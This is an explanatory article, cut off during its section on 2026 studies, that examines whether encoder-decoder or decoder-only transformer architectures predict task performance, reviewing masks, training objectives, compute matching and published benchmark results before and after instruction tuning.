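# Encoder-decoder and decoder-only models: does architecture predict which tasks a model does well?

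## What are the two architecture families, and what is each said to be good at?

A language model is a neural network that estimates which piece of text is likely to come next. It writes by repeatedly picking a likely piece and adding it to the text. Nearly all language models in use are transformers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer as a system for machine translation, and researchers have since built two main families of language model from it.

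An encoder-decoder model, such as T5 or BART (both from 2019), has two stacks of layers. The encoder processes the input, and the decoder uses the encoder's result as it generates the output. A decoder-only model, such as GPT, Llama, Claude or Gemini, has a single stack. It treats the input and output as one sequence, which it predicts piece by piece.

Surveys and textbooks associate encoder-decoder models with translation and summarisation, and decoder-only models with open-ended writing, dialogue and code. These associations may come from the network designs, but they may equally come from how people happened to train the two families.

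### Tokens, attention, layers and parameters

A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. In *From Tokens to Agents*, a guide for researchers without technical training, Barolo (2026) puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. The model stores a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, for each token in the vocabulary. The vector for "bank" starts out the same in a sentence about a river as in one about a deposit. The network's layers then adjust each vector to the text around it.

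They do so mainly through attention. From each token's vector the network computes three more: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, it multiplies that token's query with the key of every token within reach, which gives a score for each pair. It turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the average of the values under those weights. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, the paper that introduced T5, write the result in simplified form as

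yᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ

where xⱼ is the j-th vector going in, yᵢ is the i-th vector coming out, and wᵢⱼ is the weight of token j in the update of token i.

A mask can force some of these weights to zero. Causal attention masks every weight with j greater than i, so a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Bidirectional attention masks none of them, so a token can also draw on later tokens. The two families differ largely in which mask they apply to which part of the text.

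A layer consists of an attention step and a small feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector separately. The original transformer had six layers in each of its two stacks; Barolo says current models have from 12 to more than 100. The parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Most are in the matrices that produce queries, keys and values, or in the feed-forward networks, which hold about two thirds of the total. An "8B" model has eight billion parameters.

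### One request through three models

In an example from Raffel and colleagues, the input is "translate English to German: That is good." and the correct output is "Das ist gut."

In an encoder-decoder model, the encoder processes the request with bidirectional attention. If the request is to translate "That is good" into German, the vector for "That" can draw on the instruction before it and on "is" and "good" after it in every layer. The encoder's last layer produces one final vector per input token, and the decoder then generates the output one token at a time. Each decoder layer has an additional attention step, called cross-attention, that draws on the encoder's final vectors, with queries from the decoder and keys and values from the encoder. The decoder also uses causal attention to draw on the words it has already generated, such as "Das" when it generates "ist".

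In training, a causal decoder-only model receives the request, the word "target:" and the German answer as one sequence. In use, it receives everything up to and including "target:" and generates the rest. The mask is causal throughout, so the vector for "That" can depend on the instruction before it but not on "is" or "good" after it. The vector is therefore the same in "That is good" and "That soup is good", although German needs "Das" in the first and "Diese" in the second.

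Raffel and colleagues describe this as a frequently cited drawback of language models: the representation of the input is more limited than it has to be, since the whole request is available before the model writes anything. The loss is only partial, because the vectors for "good" and for "target:" come late in the sequence and can draw on all or nearly all of the request. A causal model can therefore still resolve what "That" refers to, but only at a later position. How much this hurts performance in practice has to be measured and can't be determined from the diagram of the mask.

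A prefix decoder, also known as a non-causal decoder, has a single stack like a decoder-only model but uses a different attention mask. Attention is bidirectional over the request, up to and including "target:", so "That" can attend to "good", as it can in an encoder. Attention over the German translation is causal.

| Model | "That" can draw on | "good" can draw on | To choose "gut", the model draws on |
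|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder | the whole request | the whole request | the encoder's finished vectors for the request, and "Das ist" |
| Causal decoder-only | the instruction and itself | the instruction, "That is" and itself | the request and "Das ist", layer by layer |
| Prefix decoder | the whole request | the whole request | the request and "Das ist", layer by layer |

*UL2* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) describes prefix decoders as almost encoder-decoder models with shared parameters. An encoder-decoder model processes input and output with separate parameters, whereas a prefix decoder uses the same ones for both. The encoder-decoder model's decoder also uses only the encoder's final representation of the input, while a prefix decoder computes the vectors for input and output side by side. Prefix decoders are useful in experiments because if one matches an encoder-decoder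 model on a task where a causal model does worse, the likely reason is bidirectional attention rather than the second stack.

### Four training objectives

The mask determines which tokens a model can draw on, while the training objective, a separate choice, determines the task it is trained on. The table uses another example from Raffel and colleagues, "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week," to show what the model receives and what it has to produce. The two larger UL2 examples are illustrations constructed to fit the published settings.

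| Objective | Input | Output to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Causal language modelling | nothing in advance | the whole sentence, each token from those before it |
| Prefix language modelling | Thank you for inviting | me to your party last week. |
| Span corruption | Thank you (gap A) me to your party (gap B) week. | (gap A) for inviting (gap B) last (end) |
| UL2, short gaps | as in span corruption | as in span corruption |
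| UL2, continuation | Thank you for inviting me to your party | last week. |
| UL2, large gaps | Thank you for (gap A) week. | (gap A) inviting me to your party last (end) |

*Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the formulas for the two simplest training objectives. Causal language modelling maximises the probability of the whole text x₁ … xₙ, which is the product of p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) over all positions t. Prefix language modelling uses the same product but starts it at position k, so the text before k serves as context and adds nothing to the loss, the measure of error that training reduces.

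T5 is trained with span corruption, which in the standard setting removes 15% of the tokens, in stretches of about three, and replaces each stretch with a numbered marker. The model then writes out each marker followed by the missing words, so it never has to write more than a few consecutive words of its own.

UL2 is a mixture of seven such tasks. Two are ordinary span corruption, with 15% of the text missing in gaps that average three or eight tokens. One is continuation, in which roughly the last quarter of the text is missing. The other four are extreme versions in which half the text is missing, the gaps average 64 tokens, or both. A marker at the start of each example identifies the kind of task, and users can add the same marker to a request to put the model into the matching mode.

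Tay and colleagues based the mixture on the observation that these objectives can be described as one corruption task with different settings. The settings are the average length of a gap, the share of text removed and the number of gaps. If a single gap covers the whole text, the task is roughly causal language modelling. If a single gap runs from the end of the prefix to the end of the text, it is prefix language modelling. Most of these objectives can be used with either architecture.

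In published models, though, each architecture has usually been paired with a particular training objective. GPT models are causal decoders trained with causal language modelling, while T5 is an encoder-decoder model trained with span corruption. To separate the effects of architecture and objective, Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022) trained three architectures with two objectives each in *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*, a study from the BigScience collaboration. They trained causal decoders with causal language modelling and with span corruption, and they trained prefix decoders and encoder-decoder models with prefix language modelling and with span corruption.

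### From pretraining to testing

Researchers train and test a model in stages, and a comparison between the two families can give different results at each stage. The first and by far the largest stage is pretraining, in which the model trains on general text with one of the objectives above. Developers may then fine-tune the model on a single task, such as English-to-German translation, or apply instruction tuning, which is further training on many tasks phrased as instructions with answers. Zhang and colleagues used a collection of more than 1,800 tasks for instruction tuning. Wang and colleagues used 13 billion tokens for it, compared with 168 billion tokens of web text for pretraining.

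In a zero-shot test, the prompt contains only the task. In a few-shot test, it also contains a few solved examples, such as three English sentences with their German translations, before the sentence to translate. The parameters stay fixed in both cases, so the model must infer the task from the prompt. The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), takes its title from this ability.

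Prompting of this kind suits a model trained to continue text. A model trained only with span corruption has just filled gaps, and Wang and colleagues left such models out of their main zero-shot comparison until after instruction tuning. *Bidirectional Language Models Are Also Few-shot Learners* (2022) reports that researchers had not broadly shown that models like T5 could work from prompts, which ruled these models out wherever few-shot learning mattered. The developers of GPT-3 and XGLM, a multilingual model, explicitly chose unidirectional models instead. The reputation of encoder-decoder models as specialists therefore comes partly from tests that favoured training to continue text.

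### Equal size or equal compute

Any comparison between the families has to decide what "the same size" means. To process a token, a transformer multiplies its vector by the model's matrices, and each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, as the derivation in *CWM* (2025), a report on a model for code, sets out. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimate the cost of a forward pass, meaning one run through the network without any learning, as

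operations per token ≈ 2N + 2 × layers × context length × vector width

where N is the number of parameters, leaving aside the tables that store the starting vectors. The second term is the cost of comparing tokens with one another. It is small at moderate lengths. The 8B decoder-only model of Zhang and colleagues has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers; with a context of 2,048 tokens, the second term comes to about half a billion operations, against 16 billion for the first. The rule of thumb is therefore two operations per parameter per token.

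For a request of 1,024 tokens and a reply of 1,024 tokens, a decoder-only model with 8 billion parameters passes all 2,048 tokens through all of its parameters. An encoder-decoder model with 4 billion parameters in each stack passes the input tokens through the encoder only and the output tokens through the decoder only.

| Model | Parameters | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder-only | 8B | 2 × 8 billion × 2,048 | about 33 trillion |
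| Encoder-decoder, equal parameters | 4B + 4B | 2 × 4 billion × 1,024, twice | about 16 trillion |
| Encoder-decoder, equal compute | 8B + 8B | 2 × 8 billion × 1,024, twice | about 33 trillion |

An encoder-decoder model uses the same amount of compute as a decoder-only model with half as many parameters. This ratio also holds during training. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass, so the total for both families rises from two operations per parameter to six.

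Raffel and colleagues likewise note that an encoder-decoder model with L layers in each stack has about as many parameters as a decoder-only model with 2L layers, but takes about as much compute to run as one with L layers. When they timed their models, training steps took nearly the same time for L-layer decoder-only models and encoder-decoder models with L layers per stack.

The doubling is approximate because encoder-decoder models have cross-attention, which decoder-only models lack. Wang and colleagues estimate that cross-attention made their encoder-decoder models use about 10% more compute than the decoder-only models they compared them with. The encoder-decoder models had 11 billion parameters, somewhat more than twice the decoder-only models' 4.8 billion.

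Researchers disagree about how to match the two families fairly. Tay and colleagues matched compute and acknowledged that this may slightly favour encoder-decoder models, which get twice the parameters for the same compute. Zhang and colleagues call the doubling "arguably unfair" and prefer to train both families at many sizes and compare the curves. The choice depends on whether a developer is short of memory, which limits the number of parameters, or is paying for processor time, which rises with the number of operations. Doubling the parameters may also help on some tasks more than on others, so a difference caused by size could be mistaken for one caused by architecture.

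An ordinary encoder-decoder model cannot match a decoder-only model in both parameter count and compute. Raffel and colleagues partly avoided this problem by also training an encoder-decoder model whose two stacks share the same parameters. This model has about as many parameters as a decoder-only model with L layers and uses about as much compute.

### How many tokens teach the model something

Two models can process the same text with the same compute and still get different amounts of training signal, because only the tokens a model has to predict count towards the loss. In the BigScience set-up, every training sequence had 626 tokens. Under causal language modelling, all 626 counted. Under prefix language modelling, Wang and colleagues split each sequence at a random point and computed the loss on the second part only, so about 50% of the tokens counted. Under span corruption, each sequence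 had roughly 512 input tokens and 114 output tokens, and only the output tokens, about 18% of the total, counted. Over 168 billion tokens of pretraining, that gives 168 billion predictions for causal language modelling, about 84 billion for prefix language modelling and about 31 billion for span corruption.

Architecture and training objective are not fully separable here. When a model processes its input bidirectionally, each token can draw on the tokens after it, so predicting the next token is pointless and the model can't use the next-token loss on that input. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, both families processed about 1.6 trillion tokens, but the encoder-decoder models had only 0.8 trillion to predict.

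The share of tokens a model predicts measures how much training signal it gets, but not how useful that signal is. Span corruption predicts a smaller share of tokens than prefix language modelling, yet it gave the standard encoder-decoder model of Raffel and colleagues better results after fine-tuning on all seven benchmarks or language pairs in their main comparison. Filling a gap with text on both sides may be better training for some purposes than predicting the next word of a web page.

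### The received rule and where it came from

Guruprakash and Krithika (2026) state the usual rule in *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals*. Their table of model families lists open-ended generation, dialogue and code as the typical uses of decoder-only models, and summarisation, translation and structured generation as those of encoder-decoder models. Their reason is that encoder-decoder models remain competitive where the output is a constrained rewrite of the input. Barolo describes the architectures as "optimized for different tasks" and adds that decoder-only models have largely replaced encoder-decoder models for general purposes, though encoder-decoder models keep an advantage in structured transformations where input and output are clearly separate.

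The table in Guruprakash and Krithika also lists training objectives, pairing decoder-only models with causal language modelling and encoder-decoder models with span corruption and other denoising. The rule a reader learns from such a table is therefore about two combinations of choices, each labelled by its architecture.

The translation half of the rule goes back to 2017. Vaswani and colleagues designed the transformer for turning one sequence into another, and on English-to-German translation it beat the best earlier systems by more than 2 points of BLEU, a score for overlap with human translations. The earlier systems were recurrent and convolutional networks. The comparison included no decoder-only transformer, so it didn't show whether a transformer needs an encoder to translate well.

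An early decoder-only transformer was built for summarisation, a task now said to suit encoder-decoder models. In *Generating Wikipedia by Summarizing Long Sequences*, Liu, Saleh and colleagues (2018) dropped the transformer's encoder to write the opening sections of Wikipedia articles from long collections of source documents. Their encoder-decoder transformer did best with inputs of about 500 to 1,000 tokens and failed to learn at 2,000, while the decoder-only version kept improving up to 4,000, where memory ran out. On ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with the real article, the plain decoder-only model scored 33.6 and the encoder-decoder model 34.2. A decoder-only model with more efficient attention and inputs of 11,000 tokens reached 36.2.

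The GPT models use a single stack, which OpenAI trained to predict the next token of general text. OpenAI then found that the models could perform tasks from a prompt. In 2019, for example, researchers got GPT-2 to summarise articles by adding "TL;DR:" to the end. Decoder-only models are associated with open-ended writing largely because they are trained to continue text.

T5 provided the broadest early comparison. After fine-tuning on each task, the encoder-decoder model trained with span corruption scored highest on every task. Against a causal decoder trained by causal language modelling, it scored 26.98 to 25.23 BLEU on English-to-German translation and 19.24 to 17.54 ROUGE-2 on news summarisation. On SQuAD, where the model answers questions about a passage, it got 80.9% exactly right against 53.8%. The gap in question answering stands out most, though the metrics use different scales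 and the gaps are not directly comparable. The usual statement of the rule does not mention question answering. The encoder-decoder model also had twice as many parameters as the causal decoder and a different training objective.

*BART* (Lewis, Liu and colleagues, 2019) provides an early experimental precedent for the other half of the rule. It compared the perplexity of an encoder-decoder model, trained to repair damaged text, with that of a causal language model of comparable size. Perplexity is lower when a model assigns higher probability to the correct text.

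| Task | Causal language model | BART (gap filling) |
|---|---|---|
| XSum, one-sentence news summaries | 7.00 | 6.61 |
| CNN/DM, longer news summaries | 6.56 | 5.83 |
| ConvAI2, dialogue | 11.51 | 11.05 |
| ELI5, long answers to open questions | 21.40 | 24.26 |

The causal model won only on ELI5. Lewis and colleagues suggested that BART is less effective when the input only loosely constrains the output, which is nearly the same as the modern rule. Their suggestion rested on that one dataset, which they called an outlier. On dialogue, which surveys now list as a task for decoder-only models, the encoder-decoder model did better.

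*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the GPT-3 paper, divides the tasks differently. GPT-3 did little better than chance on some tasks that involve comparing two pieces of text, such as judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The paper suggests that the lack of bidirectional attention may explain this, and lists the tasks likely to suffer: filling in blanks, comparing two passages, and giving a very short answer after carefully reading a long passage. The list does not include translation or summarisation. The explanation was a conjecture, since the experiments included no bidirectional models.

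In 2022, Tay and colleagues called it a common misconception that architecture strongly characterises a pretrained model. They found that the objective mattered more, and they regard architecture mainly as a trade-off between kinds of efficiency.

### What would confirm the rule, and what would refute it

If the rule is right, which family does better should depend on the task. Confirming it would take a matched comparison, which trains both families on the same data with either parameters or compute held equal. Encoder-decoder models would have to do better at translation and summarisation, and decoder-only models at open-ended writing, dialogue and code. This pattern should hold under both ways of matching and when the training objective changes. Scores of released models are weak evidence for or against the rule because those models also differ in their training data.

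If one family led on every task by a similar margin, that would count against the rule, because it would show that one design is better overall rather than that each suits different tasks. The rule would also fail if the ranking on a given task changed with the training stage. There is some reason to expect this, since Wang and colleagues found that instruction tuning reversed the order of the families in their zero-shot tests.

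Suppose the prefix decoder matched the encoder-decoder model on translation and summarisation, and both beat the causal decoder. That would mean bidirectional attention matters for those tasks. But the model's family would be a poor predictor of performance, because changing a decoder-only model's mask can give it bidirectional attention over its input.

Raffel and colleagues trained their baseline ten times from different random starting points, and its English-to-German scores had a standard deviation of 0.11 BLEU. A lead of 0.1 BLEU on one translation benchmark, with one training run per family, could therefore be due to chance and is not evidence for the rule.

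## Which family does better before and after instruction tuning?

Two research groups have trained both families from scratch on the same text and tested them before and after instruction tuning. Wang and colleagues (2022) compared one size per family, and Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared five sizes. In both studies, the decoder-only models scored higher straight after pretraining, but at least some of the encoder-decoder models caught up or overtook them after instruction tuning. The two studies differ on which encoder-decoder models caught up. The result after tuning also depends on which tasks are averaged and on whether the models have equal parameters or equal compute.

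### One size, six combinations

Wang and colleagues matched the families by compute. Every stack had 24 layers, which gave the decoder-only models 4.8 billion parameters and the encoder-decoder models 11 billion. Every model trained on 168 billion tokens of C4, the collection of cleaned web pages that Raffel and colleagues had built for T5. Wang and colleagues then gave each model the same instruction tuning, which they call multitask finetuning, on the training tasks of T0, an earlier instruction-tuned encoder-decoder model.

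The researchers tested the models zero-shot on two benchmarks. The EleutherAI harness has about 30 tasks with one prompt each. T0's own test set has 11 datasets with several prompts each, and a model's score on a dataset is its median accuracy across the prompts. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. A dash marks combinations that they did not test at that stage.

| Architecture and objective | EleutherAI, before tuning | EleutherAI, after | T0 tests, before tuning | T0 tests, after |
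|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal decoder, causal language modelling | 44.2 | 50.4 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| Prefix decoder, prefix language modelling | 43.5 | 48.9 | 41.8 | 54.0 |
| Encoder-decoder, prefix language modelling | 39.9 | 44.2 | 41.7 | 45.8 |
| Causal decoder, span corruption | – | 47.1 | – | 50.3 |
| Prefix decoder, span corruption | – | 51.0 | – | 55.2 |
| Encoder-decoder, span corruption | – | 51.3 | – | 60.6 |
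| Random guessing | 32.9 | 32.9 | 41.7 | 41.7 |

Before tuning, only the EleutherAI scores are informative, because every model was close to random guessing on T0's tests. On the EleutherAI tests, the causal decoder scored 4.3 points higher than the encoder-decoder model, and the prefix decoder was within a point of the causal decoder.

Instruction tuning changes the scores of models trained with span corruption the most. Halfway through pretraining, at 84 billion tokens, the encoder-decoder model trained this way scored 34.6 on the EleutherAI tasks, less than two points above guessing, while the causal decoder trained with causal language modelling scored 42.4. After instruction tuning, both half-trained models scored 49.0. With full pretraining and tuning, the encoder-decoder model led by 0.9 points on the EleutherAI tasks and 9.2 points on T0's tests.

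The encoder-decoder model trained with prefix language modelling didn't recover in the same way. It ranked last both before and after tuning, and on the EleutherAI tasks it fell further behind the causal decoder, from 4.3 to 6.2 points. Instruction tuning therefore didn't favour the encoder-decoder architecture itself. The order reverses only if each family is trained with its best objective, which was span corruption for the encoder-decoder model and causal language modelling for the causal decoder. Changing the encoder-decoder model's objective moved its tuned scores by 7 points on one benchmark and 15 on the other, more than the gap between the best models of the two families.

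These results influenced the design of at least one large model, the multilingual BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (Le Scao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) explains that the BigScience collaboration chose a causal decoder for BLOOM because it had done best before tuning. The team acknowledged that an encoder-decoder model with span corruption would do better after tuning, but thought users were unlikely to finetune such a large model because doing so is difficult. If tuning did become necessary, they could use further pretraining to convert the causal decoder into a model better suited to it, as Wang and colleagues had shown. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues described instruction tuning as an essential part of developing a language model, so the scores after tuning are more relevant to the models people use today.

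### Why the two benchmarks disagree

The lead is 9.2 points on one benchmark and 0.9 on the other, even though ten of T0's 11 test datasets are also in the EleutherAI set. Either the prompts or the additional tasks must explain the difference.

The EleutherAI prompts for the shared datasets come from the GPT-3 paper, where they had been adjusted by hand to get the best results from GPT-3. They tend to present the task, without explanation, as text for the model to continue. T0's prompts, by contrast, came from volunteers who aimed for natural and varied wording and ignored how well any model did on them.

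To separate the two explanations, Wang and colleagues used the EleutherAI prompts for all tasks and scored the shared tasks separately from the rest. The encoder-decoder models still compared well on the shared tasks, but the causal decoders did much better on the remaining ones. The choice of tasks was therefore responsible, rather than the wording of the prompts.

Much of the causal decoders' advantage on the remaining tasks came from one task, LAMBADA, in which a model must use the context of a whole passage to supply its last word. The word might be the name of a character last mentioned several sentences earlier. This is causal language modelling with one scored position, so models pretrained on that objective have already been trained on exactly this task, unlike models pretrained to fill short gaps.

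The average covers about 30 tasks, so a causal decoder that was 30 points ahead on LAMBADA and level on everything else would lead by one point. That is more than the 0.9 points by which the best encoder-decoder model led the causal decoder. The EleutherAI result after tuning is therefore best read as a tie, since a different selection of tasks could put either model ahead. Three of the tasks were also in the tuning data, so their scores after tuning don't measure how well a model handles an unfamiliar task.

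T0's test set leans toward tasks that compare two pieces of text. Five of its 11 datasets, counting the three rounds of one of them separately, are natural language inference, in which the model judges whether the first of two texts supports the second. In another, the model judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The encoder-decoder model's larger lead on T0's tests fits the GPT-3 paper's conjecture about such comparisons.

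Neither benchmark includes translation, summarisation, dialogue, long-form writing or code. Most of the tasks are multiple-choice questions, inference or sentence completion. Wang and colleagues repeat the usual rule that decoder-only models excel at open-ended generation and that a tuned encoder-decoder model may be unsuitable for it, but their experiments did not test this.

### The same question at five sizes

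Zhang and colleagues trained pairs of models, each with an encoder-decoder model (RedLLM) and a decoder-only model (DecLLM), at about 150 million, 1 billion, 2 billion, 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. The two models in a pair have the same number of parameters, even though cross-attention adds parameters to RedLLM's decoder layers.

If d is the width of a vector, an attention step has four matrices of d × d, and the feed-forward network in these models has three matrices of d × 4d. An ordinary layer therefore has 4d² + 12d² = 16d² parameters, and a layer with cross-attention has 20d². At the largest size, with d = 4,096, the two models compare as follows:

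decoder-only: 32 × 16d² = 512d²

encoder-decoder: 14 × 16d² + 14 × 20d² = 504d²

Both come to about 8.5 billion, so the encoder-decoder model uses about half the compute of its partner.

The training text was RedPajama, an open reconstruction of the data used to train the first Llama model. The researchers trained the decoder-only models on sequences of 2,048 tokens with causal language modelling. For the encoder-decoder models, they split each sequence in half, so that the encoder received the first 1,024 tokens and the decoder predicted the next 1,024. They gave both families the same modern components, such as rotary embeddings, which encode each token's position. The encoder-decoder models were less stable in training, so the researchers added an extra normalisation step to their attention layers.

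The first comparison used perplexity. All models received the first 1,024 tokens of a text, and the researchers measured how well they predicted the following 1,024. They ran this test on held-out parts of RedPajama and on Paloma, a separate collection from 16 sources. In both families perplexity fell with size roughly as a power law,

perplexity ≈ a × N^(−α)

where N is the number of parameters and a and α are constants fitted to the results. The exponent α, which measures how fast a family improves with size, was similar for the two. At equal parameters the decoder-only models were better by a steady margin. When the researchers plotted perplexity against training compute instead, the two curves nearly coincided, since the encoder-decoder models had used half as much.

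That analysis covers only finished models, all trained on the same 1.6 trillion tokens. A developer with a fixed amount of compute can also choose a larger model and stop early, or a smaller one and train it for longer. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared intermediate versions saved during training to find the lowest perplexity at each level of compute. The encoder-decoder models were slightly better at low levels of compute, and the decoder-only models were slightly better at higher ones. The researchers suggest that models learn more from each token with causal language modelling, which is plausible given that the decoder-only models had twice as many tokens to predict.

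Perplexity predicted task scores poorly. The researchers tested all models on 13 benchmarks, including science questions, arithmetic word problems, language inference and translation, and averaged the results. They then tuned the models on a collection of tasks called FLAN and repeated the tests. Each cell of the table gives the encoder-decoder score first, then the decoder-only score.

| Parameters | Zero-shot, before tuning | Few-shot, before tuning | Zero-shot, after tuning | Few-shot, after tuning |
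|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150M | 18.1 / 21.1 | 26.5 / 26.2 | 31.2 / 30.0 | 31.2 / 30.1 |
| 1B | 18.8 / 24.4 | 27.8 / 32.8 | 48.6 / 43.7 | 47.3 / 41.6 |
| 2B | 19.4 / 26.3 | 30.9 / 35.3 | 50.2 / 53.8 | 51.3 / 51.8 |
| 4B | 19.4 / 28.1 | 30.0 / 38.8 | 55.6 / 54.6 | 56.4 / 57.2 |
| 8B | 20.0 / 31.1 | 35.1 / 43.4 | 59.7 / 58.3 | 61.3 / 59.0 |

Before tuning, the decoder-only models led at every size in the zero-shot tests, and their lead grew from 3 points at 150 million parameters to 11 points at 8 billion. The encoder-decoder models barely improved with size. The 8B encoder-decoder model's score of 20.0 is no better than guessing, because eight of the 13 benchmarks offer between two and five answers, and random guessing on those eight alone would give an average of about 21 across all 13. With a few solved examples in the prompt, the encoder-decoder models improved with size but stayed 4 to 9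 points behind from 1 billion parameters upwards.

After instruction tuning, which family does better varies with model size. In the zero-shot tests, the encoder-decoder model led the decoder-only model by 4.9 points at 1 billion parameters, trailed by 3.7 at 2 billion, and led by 1.4 at 8 billion. In the few-shot tests, it trailed at both 2 and 4 billion.

The decoder-only scores rise by 10 points between 1 and 2 billion parameters but by less than one point between 2 and 4 billion, which suggests that the 1B model had an unlucky run or the 2B model a lucky one. In the zero-shot tests, the encoder-decoder models led by an average of 1.0 point across all five sizes, but their average lead was zero without the 1B pair. Because each model was pretrained only once, the safest reading is that the two families performed equally well at equal parameter counts.

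At equal compute the picture is clearer. An encoder-decoder model then competes with a decoder-only model of half its size, and it won all three such comparisons in the zero-shot tests after tuning:

| Encoder-decoder model | Decoder-only model at similar compute | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| 2B: 50.2 | 1B: 43.7 | 6.5 |
| 4B: 55.6 | 2B: 53.8 | 1.8 |
| 8B: 59.7 | 4B: 54.6 | 5.1 |

The few-shot scores give the same order, with leads of 4 to 10 points. *Encoder-Decoder Gemma* (2025) also reports that an encoder-decoder model with two 2B stacks beat a single-stack 2B model by about 7% after instruction tuning, although its developers made it by converting trained models. A developer who pays mainly for processor time therefore has reason to prefer the encoder-decoder model. The decoder-only models also had room to improve. When the researchers allowed them bidirectional attention over the input during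 tuning, the 8B model reached 63.0 zero-shot.

### Two results for prefix language modelling

Wang and colleagues trained an encoder-decoder model with prefix language modelling, and it came last in their study. After tuning, it scored 6.2 points below the causal decoder, despite having more than twice as many parameters. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues used the same objective, and their encoder-decoder models matched decoder-only models of equal size.

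The encoder-decoder models of 2025 predicted nearly ten times as many tokens in pretraining as the model of 2022, but there is little sign in the earlier study that more data would have closed the gap. Doubling pretraining from 84 to 168 billion tokens raised the tuned score of its encoder-decoder model with prefix language modelling from 43.2 to 44.2 on the EleutherAI tasks, but the score on T0's tests fell from 46.5 to 45.8. With the same doubling, the encoder-decoder model with span corruption gained 2.3 points on the EleutherAI tasks and 4.1 on T0's tests.

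Other changes could matter as much. Wang and colleagues split each sequence at a random point, which left some inputs only a few tokens long and others with almost nothing to predict, while Zhang and colleagues always split in the middle. The later models also had newer components and the extra normalisation step, and were tuned on FLAN instead of T0's tasks. No experiment has varied these choices one at a time. Still, the contrast shows that a result for "encoder-decoder models with prefix language modelling" may depend on training details that neither the architecture nor the objective specifies.

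### Inference and science questions

The averages don't show the differences between tasks. Zhang and colleagues report that, after tuning, the encoder-decoder models did far better on ANLI, while the decoder-only models did better on ARC.

ANLI tests natural language inference with examples that people wrote to mislead language models. The model gets a short passage and a statement, and decides whether the passage supports the statement, contradicts it or does neither. The input contains everything the model needs, and the difficulty is in comparing the two texts closely. ARC consists of multiple-choice school science questions with no passage. The questions are usually short, and the model has to know the answer already.

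This suggests a division between tasks that depend on analysing the input and tasks that depend on recalling facts. The 2022 results offer limited support for this division. The encoder-decoder models did comparatively well on the group of tasks that includes ANLI, and the causal decoders did comparatively well on the group that includes ARC. However, the second group also includes LAMBADA, so its total is weak evidence about ARC in particular.

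Both halves of the division have possible explanations. An encoder processes the passage and the statement with bidirectional attention, which should help it compare them. The decoder-only models of 2025 had twice as many tokens to predict in pretraining, which may have led them to memorise more facts. If that is why they did better on ARC, their advantage comes from the training signal and might disappear if the encoder-decoder models were trained for longer. Two benchmarks are also a narrow basis for a general division, and this one is not part of the textbook rule, which sorts tasks by the kind of output they require.

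### Is the early gap a matter of test format?

Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the decoder-only models scored higher before tuning mostly because their pretraining resembled the tests, not because they were more capable. A causal model learns to continue text from every position, including after very short openings, so its pretraining covers many texts similar to a one-line question followed by "Answer:". The encoder-decoder models were always given exactly 1,024 tokens of input, cut off at an arbitrary point, and trained to produce the next 1,024, so a short question with a one-word answer was unlike anything in their pretraining.

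Some of the evidence supports this. The 8B encoder-decoder model scored 20.0 in the zero-shot tests and the 4B decoder-only model scored 28.1, although their perplexity was comparable, so the difference can't come simply from how well they predict text. When the researchers cut the input from 1,024 tokens to one, the encoder-decoder models became much worse at predicting short texts, though less so at larger sizes. In the 2022 study, tuning took the encoder-decoder model with span corruption from near-random scores to the best scores. Tuning used less than a tenth as many tokens as pretraining, which is little for acquiring general abilities but probably enough for learning how to respond to a prompt.

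The mismatch with pretraining explains the few-shot results less well. Solved examples show a model what kind of answer the test requires, and they also make the prompt longer and closer to what the encoder received in pretraining. They raised the 8B encoder-decoder model's score by 15 points and its decoder-only partner's by 12, but the encoder-decoder model was still 8 points behind. Either a few examples are not enough to overcome the mismatch, or the mismatch is only part of the explanation.

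The training objective alone also doesn't seem to explain how well the prefix decoder in the study by Wang and colleagues handled prompts. It was trained with the same objective as one of the encoder-decoder models, prefix language modelling with random splits. Before tuning, however, it scored 43.5, close to the causal decoder's 44.2, while the encoder-decoder model scored 39.9. Something about using two separate stacks seems to have lowered the encoder-decoder model's score by several points, and the difference remained after tuning.

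It is also uncertain how much of the recovery in 2025 came from learning the format. The FLAN tuning ran for 190,000 steps of 1,024 examples each, or about 195 million examples. Its 1,800 tasks probably include some that closely resemble the tests, so the models may have learned relevant skills as well as the habit of answering briefly.

To test whether format causes the gap, researchers could tune both families on a few thousand examples of tasks unlike the ones in the tests and measure the gap as tuning proceeds. It should close almost at once if format is the cause, but slowly or not at all if the encoder-decoder models lack abilities that the decoder-only models have.

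A second experiment would pretrain an 8-billion-parameter decoder-only model with prefix language modelling and the same split in the middle. If its zero-shot score fell from 31 towards 20, the objective would be the cause. If it stayed near 31, the architecture would be the cause.

It would also help to test untuned encoder-decoder models with prompts designed for them. Zhang and colleagues cite *Bidirectional Language Models Are Also Few-shot Learners* as a reason to think their encoder-decoder models may be able to do more than ordinary zero-shot prompts show.

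### Comparisons from 2026

Newer experiments mostly test models before instruction tuning. In *Block-Based Double Decoders*, Alexander, Bradley and colleagues (2026) trained encoder-decoder models with span corruption and decoder-only models with causal language modelling. The models had between 6 million and 100 million parameters and processed up to 1 billion tokens. Losses from the two objectives are not comparable, so the researchers then trained all the models on prefix language modelling, with a tenth as many tokens as in pretraining, and compared their losses on that task.

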